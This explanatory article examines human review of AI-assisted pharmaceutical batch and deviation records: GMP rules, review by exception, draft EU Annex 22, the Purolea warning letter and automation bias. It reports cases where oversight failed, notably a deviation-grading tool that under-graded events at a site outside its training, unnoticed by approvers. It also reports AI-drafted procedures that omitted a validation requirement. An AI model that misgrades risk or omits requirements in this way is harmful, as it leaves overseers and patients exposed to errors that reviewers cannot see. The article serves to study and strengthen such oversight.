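# Human review of AI-generated batch and deviation records, and how review by exception can fail

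## Batch records, deviations and review by exception

Pharmaceutical companies make medicines in batches and keep a batch record for each one, a full account of how staff made, tested and packaged it. Good manufacturing practice (GMP), the legally backed rules for making medicines consistently and to specification, requires a review of this record before the batch goes on sale. It also requires the company to record and assess every deviation, meaning a departure from an approved procedure, limit or specification. For decades people did this work line by line on paper, and many still do, but software now does a growing share of it. Some programs check each entry against fixed limits and show a reviewer only the entries that fail, which is called review by exception. Newer programs use artificial intelligence to write deviation reports, suggest how serious a deviation is, or choose what a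 person will look at. A human still signs at the end, and the main difficulty is how much that person can catch after seeing only part of the record.

### One batch of tablets

A hypothetical but ordinary batch might be 400,000 tablets of 250 mg each, or 100 kg of powder. Before production starts, the plant issues a copy of the approved master instructions. According to *Documentation and Records*, a survey of GMP requirements, staff at this stage confirm that the copy is the correct version, give it a unique batch number, and record that the room and equipment are clean and free of anything left from the previous product.

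Staff fill in the record as they make the batch. An operator weighs each ingredient and enters the quantity and the supplier's lot number, and a colleague checks the weighing and initials it. Granulation, drying, blending and compression each add times, temperatures, machine numbers and the results of in-process tests such as tablet weight. The packaging record holds specimens of the printed cartons with their batch code and expiry date, and a count of cartons issued, used, destroyed and returned. The European Commission's *Chapter 4* (2011), the documentation chapter of the EU's GMP guide, sets out most of these contents. The US list, eCFR's *Batch production and control records* (1978), is much the same. It includes the names of the people who performed and checked each significant step or, if a machine performed the step, the name of the person who checked the machine's work.

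In *From Paper to Structured JSON*, Agarwal, Bendre and Rojkova (2026) describe batch records of more than 100 pages that mix tables, calculations, images and handwriting, and put the quality review at about three hours each. All three work for MasterControl, which sells software for this purpose. PharmTech's *Review by Exception*, a trade article in favour of such software, gives an average of 48 hours, with some reviews reaching 500. It cites no source for those numbers and covers biopharmaceuticals, which are more complicated to make than tablets. Neither figure is a sound basis for a business case unless reviews have also been timed at the plant in question.

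At the end of compression, the operator counts 372,000 good tablets, which is 93.0% of the theoretical yield. This is a deviation because the batch instructions allow 95.0 to 103.0%, the range in a sample record that Agarwal and colleagues reproduce.

### From deviation to release

WHO's *Deviation Handling and Quality Risk Management* (2013), a non-binding guidance note for vaccine makers, describes the usual sequence. Staff first ask whether the event could affect the product or its process, and whether it breaks a written procedure or specification. If the answer to both is no, they log it as an "incident" and take no further action. Otherwise they open a deviation and grade it. A minor deviation doesn't affect any quality attribute, critical process parameter or critical piece of equipment. A major deviation affects at least one of these but is unlikely to harm patients, while a critical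 deviation is highly likely to harm them.

The grade of a deviation can depend on where it occurs. In WHO's list, a pressure difference outside its limits is minor in a low-grade washing area but major where staff fill sterile product. Using an expired active ingredient is critical. The list is not wholly consistent with its own definitions, because it grades an out-of-range parameter "defined as non-critical" as major. According to the note, a firm could justify other gradings, so two competent people may well disagree about the same event.

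The grade determines how much work follows. For a minor deviation, staff describe the event, correct it, confirm that the correction worked and file the entry, without having to look for a root cause. A major or critical deviation also calls for a decision on the batch, a root-cause investigation, and corrective and preventive actions (CAPA). One common way to find the root cause is to ask "why" up to five times. For example, a yield might be low because the press rejected underweight tablets, which were underweight because the powder flowed unevenly. The powder flowed unevenly because the granules were damp, and they were damp because a probe in the dryer read two degrees high and the dryer ran too cool. The problem therefore concerns the moisture content of the remaining tablets as well as the number lost. Under WHO's scheme alone, staff could have graded the low yield as minor and closed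 the case before anyone asked about the dryer. US law is stricter on this point. eCFR's *Production record review* requires a thorough investigation of any unexplained yield outside its limits, and requires the investigation to extend to other batches that may share the fault.

The fix here might be a new probe and more frequent calibration. Quality assurance approves it, and the investigator must not be the approver. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, 2026) lists this separation of duties among the fixed constraints on any software that handles deviations. Staff then verify that the fix worked and close the case. Verification can take months, so some firms track it separately and close the deviation sooner.

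By this time operators and checkers have initialled their steps, and the person responsible for processing has approved the whole record. In the United States the quality unit, the part of the firm that is independent of production and can reject a batch, then reviews and approves the record. In the EU a Qualified Person, a named individual, must certify each batch. The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015) divides release into checking the batch's manufacture and testing, certifying it, and transferring it to saleable stock. The Qualified Person may certify a batch with an unexpected deviation if the product meets its registered specifications and an assessment finds the impact negligible, so the 372,000 tablets could still reach pharmacies. ECA Academy's *Who should review a Batch Record?* points out that the Qualified Person doesn't have to read the record personally. The rules require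 only that the record be available, so certifiers could rely on someone else's reading well before software did any of it.

### How review by exception works

An electronic batch record takes readings directly from scales and machines, stamps each with a time, and ties each signature to a login. Software can then check the data entry by entry, which it cannot do with ink on paper. *Important cGMP Considerations For Implementing Electronic Batch Records* (Sandle, 2021) cites a case study in which human errors fell by 75% after a switch from paper.

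A patent, *Quality review management system with configurable exception rules* (2023), describes the typical parts of a review-by-exception system. A configuration tool lets a user write rules, an engine checks the process data against them, and a screen shows the results to a quality reviewer. For the tablets, the rules might require a yield between 95.0 and 103.0%, a drying temperature within its range, a second signature on every weighing, and steps in the right order. The software flags any entry that fails a rule as an exception for human attention and archives the rest without anyone reading them. Emerson's *Quality Review Manager*, a commercial product, also raises an exception when someone forces a step out of its normal course. The reviewer may find an innocent explanation for an exception or may open a deviation.

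PharmTech's article attributes the standard definition to the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE), an industry association. Software screens manufacturing and quality data in order to present "only critical process exceptions as required by approvers", who then decide what happens to the product. Much rests on the word "critical", since somebody has to settle in advance, for every entry, what would count. Bosshard, Schneider and Fretz, in *Manufacturing Execution Systems*, are blunter about the remainder of the record, which is "normally not reviewed". They accept this only if the firm has fully validated the process, equipment and systems, that is, has documented proof that each does what it should. The EU guide has contained a similar allowance since 2011: for a validated process under continuous monitoring, automatic reports may consist of compliance summaries and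 exceptions. The draft revision, PIC/S's *Chapter 4*, keeps it. (PIC/S is an international association of medicines inspectorates.)

Firms want review by exception because it saves time. The most detailed account, *Three strategies help life sciences companies implement more successful review by exception*, is by Cook, a product manager at the vendor Emerson, and describes one unnamed customer. Average release time there fell from four weeks to six hours, and the plant "auto-released" 50 to 60% of batches as soon as they finished. Part of the gain came from reporting exceptions within ten minutes, while the operators who could explain them were still on shift. Staff had cleared most exceptions before the batch ended. *Digitizing Review and Release*, from another vendor, Vimachem, claims a cut from three days to under six hours at a site with twelve packaging lines. Both vendors are promoting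 their products, and their figures measure speed. Cook doesn't report how many errors reviewers caught before and after the change, which is what matters to patients. In the EU, even an "auto-released" batch cannot go on sale until a Qualified Person has certified it.

### Written rules, trained models and language models

Most review by exception uses written rules. For example, an engineer enters a yield limit, and the program applies it the same way every time until someone edits it. Anyone can read the rule and see what it covers, but it covers only what its author foresaw.

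A trained model gets its behaviour from examples. Developers run it on data from past batches, and an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers until its output separates usual batches from unusual ones. No one writes down the boundary between them or can read it the way they would read a set limit. A language model is also a trained model, fitted to very large amounts of text, and it can read and write prose.

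If the tablet yield had been 95.4%, it would have passed the written rule, but a model trained on two hundred earlier batches, nearly all above 98%, would probably have flagged it. A language model could also use the operator's comment, "powder sticking again, slowed the press", which neither the rule nor the trained model can interpret. But it might misread the comment or give a different answer on a second run. European regulators based their first limit on whether a model's answers are repeatable. The draft in PIC/S's *Annex 22* covers trained models that return identical outputs for identical inputs, and would keep language models out of critical applications, meaning those with direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. The European Medicines Agency has since reopened the question and scheduled a workshop on it for summer 2026, according to GMP-Verlag's *Annex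 22*.

### Drafting, classifying and routing

"AI in batch review" can refer to very different jobs, and what a model does in the workflow matters at least as much as how it works. *Electronic Batch Record Drafting and Auto Reconciliation AI for Pharma Plants*, from the vendor iFactory, describes a single product in which a language model writes the narrative sections, fixed rules verify signatures and timestamps, and a trained model flags unusual values.

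Drafting is the use of AI with the most enthusiastic support. An ISPE blog post proposes that language models inside ordinary office software do the repetitive writing in deviation reports, so that staff can concentrate on the investigation. Rombach and colleagues class drafting an initial deviation summary as low-risk and suitable for full automation. That seems too generous, because if the summary omits the remark about sticking powder, anyone who grades the deviation from the summary won't see it. Exponent (2026), a consultancy, reports that the US Food and Drug Administration has already sent a warning letter to a manufacturer that used generative AI to write product specifications and operating procedures.

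Transcription carries a similar risk, because a rule that runs on the converted record cannot check a value that was lost in conversion. Agarwal and colleagues used language models to convert three real paper batch records into structured data. On their worked example, calculations and units scored 100%, but field-level accuracy was 79%. The composite score was 89%, which counts as "Excellent" on their scale.

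A model that checks or classifies records gives a verdict, as in Rombach and colleagues' example of grading a deviation. Software gives the language model a description of the event, extracts from the procedures and the grades of past cases, and accepts only "minor", "major" or "critical" in reply. It can also ensure that "critical" leads to a report to the regulator. It cannot check whether the grade is right, so it would accept "minor" for the damp granules. Rombach and colleagues would have a person review any grade that triggers mandatory reporting, and any case where the model's uncertainty is high. A grade that is too low but given with high confidence would trigger neither review.

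Errors in routing, the choice of which items reach a person at all, are harder to notice. A reviewer can see a bad draft or a wrong grade on the screen and doubt it, but an item that the software wrongly holds back leaves the record unflagged, with nothing for the reviewer to question. Classification can turn into routing without anyone planning it. At the plant Cook describes, each exception's severity level determines which signatures it needs, up to management for the highest level, so a wrong level also changes who reviews the exception.

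### Terms for checkers and their errors

Sensitivity is the share of real problems that a checker, human or machine, detects. If a month's records contain twenty wrong entries and the software flags eighteen, its sensitivity is 90%. A false alarm is a flag on an item with no real problem, such as an exception raised only because an operator typed "shift change, 14:00" in a comment field. Sensitivity and false alarms tend to rise together. For example, a tighter yield limit will catch more bad batches and also stop more good ones.

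Automation bias is a person's tendency to accept an automated output, or the absence of a flag, instead of checking for themselves. PharmTech (2026) describes a hypothetical reviewer who has a week to approve forty AI-drafted deviation rationales, all clean and authoritative. A reviewer who signs the thirty-fifth because it reads like the others shows this bias, as does one who doesn't open the drying chart because nothing on it was flagged.

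Vigilance decrement is the fall in detection of rare signals as a monitoring task goes on. A reviewer who would notice a missing second signature at nine in the morning can miss the same gap after three hours of faultless pages. The prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and rest does not cure it. A reviewer at a plant where one record in ten lacks a signature expects gaps and looks for them. At a plant where only one record in a thousand does, the same reviewer is more likely to miss a gap, even when rested.

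## What the rules require of human reviewers

US rules require the quality unit to review every batch record, and EU rules require the Qualified Person to certify every batch, but neither duty specifies how many entries a human must read. Many supposed requirements on that point come from guidance, regulators' answers to comments, or consultants, which don't all carry the same force. US regulations bind manufacturers directly. The EU's GMP guide interprets binding legislation, and its new drafts on computer systems and AI are not yet in force.

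### Who reviews, and what they must investigate

The US federal regulation *§ 211.192 Production record review* (eCFR) requires the quality unit to review and approve all production and control records before the firm releases or distributes a batch, to determine whether staff followed the approved written procedures. *§ 211.22 Responsibilities of quality control unit* (eCFR) gives the unit the "authority" to review records for errors and to make sure that staff have fully investigated any they find. The duty to review comes from § 211.192, although ECA Academy cites § 211.22 as its source.

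The two sections also have different targets. A record can comply with every procedure and still contain an error that a check for compliance alone would miss, such as a reading from the faulty dryer probe.

Section 211.192 requires review of all records but does not specify how to read them. A firm could argue that it has reviewed a record if software tested every entry and a member of the quality unit approved the result. An inspector could reply that the unit has not reviewed a page that none of its members has seen. The definition of the quality unit in § 210.3 of the same regulations helps a little. The unit is a person or organisational element that the firm designates, so software can be the unit's tool but not the reviewer. The firm's argument is stronger if the unit itself approved the exception rules, because § 211.22 makes the unit responsible for approving or rejecting any procedure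 or specification that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity.

The duty to investigate an unexplained yield also applies to any other unexplained discrepancy and to any failure of a batch or ingredient to meet its specifications, even after the batch has left the warehouse. The investigation must cover other products that the same fault may have affected, and staff must record their conclusions and follow-up. A discrepancy triggers this duty only if it is unexplained, so if a language model drafts a plausible reason for a low yield and a reviewer accepts it, the firm may see no need to look further.

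### When a machine does the work

eCFR's *§ 211.68 Automatic, mechanical, and electronic equipment* permits computers in drug manufacture if they perform satisfactorily and the firm routinely checks them under a written programme. Staff must also check the accuracy of what goes into a computer and what comes out, to a degree that depends on the system's complexity and reliability. This is about as close as US law comes to a rule on batch review software. A simple yield check with years of good results would need less attention than a newly trained model.

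Some production steps normally require two people, one to perform the step and one to check it. Since 2008, § 211.68 has allowed a machine to replace the first person in weighing and adding ingredients, calculating yield, cleaning equipment and other significant steps, provided that one person checks that the machine performed properly. eCFR's *§ 211.188 Batch production and control records* (1978) requires the batch record to identify that person. This allowance for machines does not extend to the final review under § 211.192.

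The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explained the 2008 change in the Federal Register (2008) and answered comments from manufacturers, consultants and others. Some commenters wanted validated systems with real-time alarms to run without human verification. The FDA refused because it still considered a person necessary to verify that such systems were operating as planned and to watch for abnormalities. Another commenter argued that validating the software beforehand was more reliable than having a person check at the time. The agency replied that confirming a system's validated status could not replace checking how it had performed.

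One commenter asked the FDA to count a barcode scan as the second check when an operator adds an ingredient by hand and the scan confirms that it is the right one. The FDA accepted that such a system was possible but would not let firms rely solely on equipment to verify what people had done. This case resembles review by exception, in which operators also do much of the work and software checks it. But the FDA was discussing production steps, so its answer applies to final record review only by analogy. Its treatment of laboratory records, which a second person must review for accuracy and completeness, may be a better guide. Commenters asked the agency to relax that requirement for automated tests, and it declined.

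The human check can still be fairly light. The FDA did not expect staff to repeat a computer's calculations by hand, and reworded the rule to make that clear. For automated cleaning, a commenter proposed that the operator only confirm that the system had reported success without alarms. The agency answered that the system's outputs would normally be key evidence, but not necessarily the only evidence, and that the manufacturer should periodically check that they are reliable. It suggested verifying that an alarm works, monitoring how much cleaning agent a cycle uses, or testing the rinse independently. The equivalent in batch review would be to give the software a record with a known fault and see whether it raises an exception.

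FDA's *CPG Sec. 425.500 Computerized Drug Processing* (1987), first issued in 1982, sets a more demanding test. It covers how a batch record should identify the "person" who checked a step when a computer did the checking. The firm must validate the program, document its checks, and record specific checks at the first step, the last step and any point where the process branches. It must also show that the computer examines the same conditions a human would look for, at least as accurately. A yield rule that doesn't take account of the operator's comment about sticking powder would fail this test if a human checker would have read the comment. In 2008 a commenter took the policy as permission to automate checking entirely, and the FDA rejected that reading.

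### The Purolea warning letter

In the warning letter that Exponent described, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), FDA applied these rules to AI. Purolea made homeopathic drug products in Livonia, Michigan. FDA investigators visited in October 2025 and found insects and filth in the building, and the firm had released products without testing them for microbes. Purolea told the investigators that it had used AI agents to create specifications, procedures and master production or control records, which are the approved templates from which a plant issues each batch record.

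The FDA cited Purolea under § 211.22(c), the provision on approving procedures and specifications, for failing to review documents drafted with AI. It did not object to AI as a drafting aid, but it did record "overreliance" on it. Purolea had distributed drugs without first validating its process, and said it didn't know about the requirement because the AI agent's output had never included it.

The letter does not concern AI review of executed batch records (the completed records of actual batches). The FDA did find that Purolea's quality unit had failed to ensure review of batch records before release, but it listed this as a separate failure and did not attribute it to AI. The broadest passage applies if Purolea resumes production and uses AI in GMP work. An authorised human from its quality unit must then review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". Taken literally,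 this would include a model's finding that a record contains no exceptions. However, the FDA's examples are procedures and specifications, and it was writing to one firm about that firm's violations, so the passage only weakly supports a general ban on leaving records unread.

The letter still matters for batch review, because exception rules usually take their limits from the master record. Suppose an AI-drafted master for the 250 mg tablets set the lower yield limit at 90.0% instead of 95.0%, and nobody noticed. The batch with a 93.0% yield would pass without an exception, and so would every later batch like it. Reviewers could not find the mistake by checking executed records against that master.

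### What the Qualified Person must do personally

EU rules make one person, the Qualified Person, responsible for certifying a batch but let that person delegate most of the work. Under Annex 16, the European Commission's guidance on batch release, the Qualified Person must personally ensure only three things before certification: that the manufacturing licence permits it, that the firm has met any further duties in national law, and that a register or equivalent document records the certification.

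Annex 16 lists another 21 points that the Qualified Person must ensure are met but may delegate to trained staff or third parties. These include that all records are complete and endorsed by appropriate personnel, and that investigations have gone far enough to support certification. ECA Academy, a commentator, suggests that the Qualified Person's assistants could do a short review from a checklist, which Annex 16 neither requires nor forbids.

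The delegation is to people, so reliance on software needs a different basis. Annex 16 recognises that the Qualified Person must rely on the firm's quality system, and says they should have "on-going assurance that this reliance is well founded". Anyone who certifies batches on the strength of exception reports therefore needs continuing evidence that the reports include what they should. A three-year-old validation report would hardly be enough. The Qualified Person should also take into account any deviation that could affect compliance, which is impossible if neither staff nor software has detected it.

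The European Commission and PIC/S draft revision of the guide's documentation chapter would make manufacturers accountable for the integrity of any record that AI has produced or processed. They could not pass that accountability to their software suppliers.

### How much may go unread

The EU guide's allowance for summary and exception reports is often the best authority a firm has for review by exception, but it covers the contents of a report and does not exempt anyone from reviewing the batch. The draft chapter is more explicit about certificates of analysis, which summarise a product's test results. It allows these to be based wholly or partly on summaries and exception reports from real-time monitoring, in line with the product's approved marketing authorisation, so a regulator has had the chance to examine the arrangement beforehand.

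Regulators have gone furthest in accepting selective review of audit trails. An audit trail is the log a computer keeps of who created, changed or deleted data, when, and why. PIC/S's *Annex 11*, the draft on computerised systems, contains the remark that "reviewing all entries in an audit trail record may not be effective". It calls for targeted reviews that concentrate on changes to critical processes or data, and it encourages firms to use software tools for this. Several conditions apply:

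- A written procedure must settle who reviews what, and when.
- The reviewer must not have been directly involved in the activities under review.
- The review should check the reason for each change, and look for errors, omissions and repeated activities.
- It should take place before batch release, unless the firm can justify the risk of finding an unwarranted change later.
- Reviews with a direct impact on release must be available to the Qualified Person.

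This is sensible for a log that may hold thousands of routine actions, but an audit trail is not a batch record. It can show that someone changed a drying temperature from 62 to 60 degrees, but not that an unchanged reading was wrong. A firm that cites the remark about audit trails to justify leaving most of a batch record unread is applying it too broadly.

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) took a similar position earlier. Its *'GXP' Data Integrity Guidance and Definitions* (2018) allows firms to review audit trails through exception reports, which it defines as validated search tools that find "predetermined 'abnormal' data or actions" for a reviewer to examine. Because the criteria are predetermined, an exception report, like any written rule, can catch only what someone specified in advance.

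For data review in general, the agency accepts that automated reports may reduce manual checking, provided the firm validates the reports and locks them against changes. Reviewers must have enough knowledge and system access to reach the raw data. They must also sign and date a positive statement of whether they found any issues, so a blank exception list alone is not a completed review. The agency warns that people may verify data poorly because they rely too heavily on a system's validated state.

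Draft Annex 11 also requires firms to install alarms wherever they rely on a system to notify them of an event that calls for action to protect the product, patients or data. Its section on alarms doesn't mention exception reports, but a reviewer who reads only exceptions relies on the system in the same way. If the section applies, the firm must justify its alarm limits and restrict who can change them. Only authorised users may acknowledge a critical alarm, and they must add a comment explaining why. The system must keep a log that ordinary users cannot edit, and the firm must periodically review whether people responded properly and in time.

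An alarm log contains only alarms that went off, so reviewing it cannot reveal a fault that triggered no alarm. Validation has to cover that risk. The draft calls for particular attention to alarms, product release and "negative testing", in which testers enter bad data to confirm that the system rejects it.

### What draft Annex 22 would require

Under draft Annex 22, from PIC/S and the EU, Annex 11 still governs exception rules written by an engineer. The draft requires trained models in critical applications to give repeatable outputs and to be static, which means that their internal numbers do not change once they are in use.

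The draft excludes generative AI on the grounds that outputs must be repeatable, but this reasoning is incomplete. Developers can switch off most of the randomness in a language model so that it usually gives the same answer to the same input, yet the draft still excludes such a model. The draft would have been clearer if it had also named the other concerns, such as fluent statements that are false.

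Language models may still do non-critical work if qualified staff take responsibility for checking that the outputs are suitable. The draft separates critical from non-critical use by "direct impact" but gives no test for whether an impact is direct. A vendor could call a deviation summary non-critical because a person grades the deviation afterwards, even though an omission in the summary can determine the grade.

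#### Proving that the model is good enough

Clause 4.3 requires the acceptance criteria for a model to be at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces. The firm must therefore know how well that process performs. For batch review, this means knowing what share of errors the human reviewers catch, and few firms can comply by pointing to review times. (The clause refers to paragraph 2.7 of draft Annex 11, which is about security. The matching paragraph is 2.8.)

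A model can meet clause 4.3 while the whole process gets worse, so reviewers need to read the two drafts together. Suppose people reading full records find 88% of errors. A model with a sensitivity of 90% then replaces their first reading, and they see only what it flags. If they correctly recognise 95% of the real errors among those flags, the combined process finds 85.5% of all errors (0.90 × 0.95). That is fewer than before, even though the model alone finds more than the old process did. Paragraph 2.8 of draft Annex 11 would cover this case, since it forbids any increase in the overall risk of a process when a computer takes over manual work.

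Showing that a model is good enough also takes many faulty records. The draft requires test sets, and each subgroup within them, to be large enough for adequate statistical confidence. If a model catches all of 29 faulty records, a tester can be 95% confident that its sensitivity is at least 90%, because a model with exactly 90% sensitivity would catch all 29 less than 5% of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). If one record in a thousand lacks a signature, a plant would need about 29,000 records to collect 29 natural examples. The firm could insert faults into good records instead, but the draft discourages generated test data and requires a full justification for using it.

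#### Uncertain outputs and changing inputs

Clause 9.2 covers confidence scores, a model's estimates of how likely its outputs are to be correct. Firms should set a threshold so that the model classifies only where suitable, and consider having it return "undecided" when the score is very low. The draft does not specify who then decides, though a human reviewer is the obvious choice. A threshold also would not catch wrong outputs with high confidence scores, which Rombach and colleagues' review triggers would miss too.

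Clause 10.4 requires firms to check regularly whether incoming data still fall within the range for which they tested the model, and to define measures of drift. For example, a new supplier's powder might dry more slowly than any in the training data. The written temperature limits might still be right, but the training data would no longer represent a normal batch. Monitoring can show that incoming data fall outside the tested range, but staff must still find out whether the model's answers are wrong.

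#### Less testing in exchange for more review

Clauses 3.3 and 10.5 apply when a model only gives input to a human decision and the firm has put less effort into testing it. The firm must then describe the operator's responsibility, train the operator, and monitor how consistently that person performs, as it would for any other manual process. It must also keep records. Depending on how critical the process is and how little the model has been tested, the procedure may require a person to review or test every output.

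Having a person review every output in exchange for less testing is workable for a model that grades deviations. The model proposes a grade, such as "minor" for a low yield, and a person reads the evidence and accepts or changes the grade every time. The firm does less testing but uses more staff time. This tradeoff makes little sense for review by exception, because leaving a record unflagged is also an output. A person would have to examine the unflagged records too, which removes the time saving. A firm that wants its staff to see only exceptions should therefore expect to test the model in full.

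Both clauses apply only where the firm has reduced its testing, which is a weakness in the drafting. If the firm has tested the model thoroughly, general training duties still apply, but it has no explicit duty to monitor the performance of the person who makes the final decision. Yet a reviewer who has seen a good model be right for months has more reason to stop checking than one who works with a poor model. It would be better to require monitoring of reviewers wherever a firm counts human review as a safeguard.

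### Where the drafts stand

The EU and PIC/S published the drafts of Chapter 4, Annex 11 and Annex 22 together on 7 July 2025 and invited comments until 7 October, according to NSF's *Revised EU- PIC/S GMP on Documentation, Computer Systems and AI* (2025). The European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* has since closed. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) reports that the responses suggested support for potentially allowing generative AI in medicines manufacturing. The EMA organised a workshop for experts to present evidence in open session on 30 June 2026 and for the drafting group to consider it in private on 1 July. The agency expects a report to follow and is still weighing the consultation results.

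The workshop did not amend the 2025 draft, as the software vendor Scilife notes, and the 2011 version of Annex 11 still applies. IntuitionLabs (2026), another vendor, found in August that no final version of Annex 22 had replaced the draft. A firm buying software now cannot know whether the final version will still exclude language models from critical uses. If regulators allow language models in those uses, the terms of human review will matter more, because a model that can answer the same question in different ways is harder to test in advance.

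### Other sign-off rules: the AI Act and aircraft maintenance

The FDA and the UK regulator use the term "overreliance", while Article 14 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses the psychological term "automation bias". Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But being aware of a bias is an undemanding requirement, and Article 14 sets no level of performance for overseers. It is stricter about identifying people remotely from biometric data, where in most cases at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

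Batch review software would not normally count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. An AI system can be high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that requires an outside assessment under certain EU product laws. The Act's list of those laws includes the ones on medical devices but not the ones on medicines. A system can also be high-risk if it is intended for a use the Act lists as sensitive, in areas such as policing, education, credit and employment. Checking manufacturing records is not on that list, but monitoring and evaluating workers' performance is. The same software could therefore become high-risk if a firm used it to evaluate its operators, for instance by ranking them by how many exceptions their entries cause.

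Under the Act as adopted, the high-risk rules apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. A firm that scores its operators can find the date that applies to it in the current consolidated text of the Act.

Under the US aviation rule 14 CFR 43.9, a mechanic who approves finished maintenance work enters a description of it, the date, a signature and a certificate number. The signature approves the aircraft's return to service only for that work. A Qualified Person's certificate, by contrast, covers the whole batch, including steps that the person never saw. Drug makers could use similarly limited signatures for their reviewers. Draft Annex 11 already provides for systems that prompt users for the meaning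 of an electronic signature, and a firm could offer "exceptions reviewed" and "full record reviewed" as separate choices. In the United States, someone in the quality unit would still have to approve the whole record.

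## Reasons for requiring a human, and objections to them

The five main reasons for keeping a person in batch review call for different things. Some concern accountability, meaning that an identifiable person answers for the release. Others concern detecting errors or having the authority to stop a batch. A rule can secure one of these without the others. A Qualified Person who certifies the 250 mg tablets from a blank exception list is accountable for them and had the authority to refuse, but could not have detected damp granules that the software never flagged. Software can block a release automatically but cannot be held accountable. An operator who saw the powder sticking detected the problem but had no authority to hold the batch.

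In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that to reduce the risks of an AI system, a person needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and the intention to do the job properly. They argue that the first three also make someone morally responsible. On this view, a firm can make a reviewer legally answerable, but not morally responsible, by putting the reviewer's name on a form.

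Reviewers can also have less authority than the procedure suggests, for example if they may reject any batch but their bonus depends on how many go out each week. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes among its design principles that people working under a throughput target should be able to override a system without harming their careers. According to Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, the phrase "human in the loop" hides the problem. An engineer's control loop carries commands back to the machine, whereas a colleague who asks to be "kept in the loop" only wants information. A reviewer who learns of an exception after the batch has shipped is in the loop only in the second sense.

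### Someone must answer for the release

If a bad batch harms patients, they need someone to hold responsible, and software cannot lose a professional licence. Drapeau (2026) writes in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that staff can share their work with a model but not their signature. Craig Rayner, who runs a company that develops AI tools for drug development, says in BioCentury's *The War of the Claudes* (2026) that "AI will not take the blame for you." A person who must sign a record also has a reason to review it carefully and to demand any missing evidence before signing.

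The objection is that a signature may settle who takes the blame without improving the review. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The operator becomes a "moral crumple zone" that protects the technology by absorbing the blame for a failure the operator could barely control. Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators knew that something was wrong but lacked the information and authority to correct it. News coverage concentrated on their mistakes, although managers had ignored filters that kept causing trouble. A batch reviewer would be in a similar position if investigators asked why she approved a record containing a faulty reading that the system never showed her.

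Four experiments with 1,801 people in total give this some support (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*). Participants read about a two-member bank team that had made a damaging mistake, with no indication of which member caused it. They held the human more responsible when the other member was an AI than when it was a person, by 7 to 14 points on a 100-point scale. They did so even when they imagined themselves as the human. They appeared to reason that the AI had less freedom to act otherwise. The scenarios were imagined and the researchers did not preregister the studies, so the size of the effect in a real investigation is uncertain.

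People may also feel less responsible when software leaves them little to decide. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. In each emergency, the software either offered all six possible actions or narrowed them to four, two or one. Participants with one action made better decisions than the others but felt less responsible when the drone crashed. With two actions they felt as responsible as with six, but their decisions were no better. Participants could also reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, and it wouldn't have saved the drone. Rejecting a batch, by contrast, does protect patients, so a batch reviewer has a meaningful choice as long as rejection is practical.

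Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give massive overdoses in six known accidents. The technicians' screens indicated that the machine had not delivered the dose, and Elish notes that the fault had been traced to the manufacturer before the press reported it. Elish also discusses public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. In drug manufacturing, the FDA held Purolea responsible as a firm for its use of AI. The risk of a crumple zone is probably greater in the EU, where one named individual certifies the batch. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) recommends that the law take account of what each arrangement lets the human do, because many failures are outside that person's control. Accountability is a good reason to have a named signatory, but it doesn't determine how much of the record they should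 read.

### A second check catches what the first one misses

GMP relies on second checks throughout production, and the arithmetic strongly supports them. In the earlier example, software that caught 90% of errors and reviewers who saw only its flags together found 85.5%. If reviewers also read the full record and find 88% of the errors the software missed, they add 8.8 percentage points (0.10 × 0.88), bringing the total to 94.3%.

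A reviewer who sees only the flags contributes none of those 8.8 points. The reviewer can do useful work by removing false alarms, but can't catch errors that were never flagged.

Even the 94.3% figure holds only if the errors the software misses are no harder for people to find than other errors. They will often be harder, because a reading from a faulty probe looks normal to both the software and the reviewer. The benefit shrinks further if the reviewer reads a model's summary instead of the record, since the summary may leave out whatever the model overlooked. Having more people read the same summary doesn't help much. Rayner warns that a team relying on a single system can miss the same things the system misses and become more confident because everyone agrees.

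In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, Sachin Bhandari describes how this can happen with deviations, using the case of a European drug maker that Bhandari advised as a consultant. The company had an AI tool that read each incident description, asked the person reporting it a few questions and proposed a risk grade, which the quality team then approved. The tool was trained on data from a site that made sterile products, but the company also used it at a packaging site. When it didn't find words such as "sterile", it graded the event low or medium. Some of those deviations should have been graded high. The approvers found every grade plausible, and the pattern emerged only when a periodic review compared several months of results by site.

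Bhandari does not report how many grades were wrong, and one consultant's account can't establish how common such failures are. Still, it shows that human approval of every output is not necessarily an independent check. The check would be stronger if the approver graded the event from the original evidence before seeing the tool's answer, but this takes more time.

### People notice what nobody anticipated

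An experienced reviewer can reason about an event that no rule covers and no example in a model's training data matches. If an operator writes that the granules smelled of solvent, the reviewer can ask where the solvent came from even if no procedure mentions smells. Sterz and colleagues list better judgment of single or unusual cases among people's hopes for human oversight. The hope has some basis, since they also cite studies in which operators caught errors made by automated systems.

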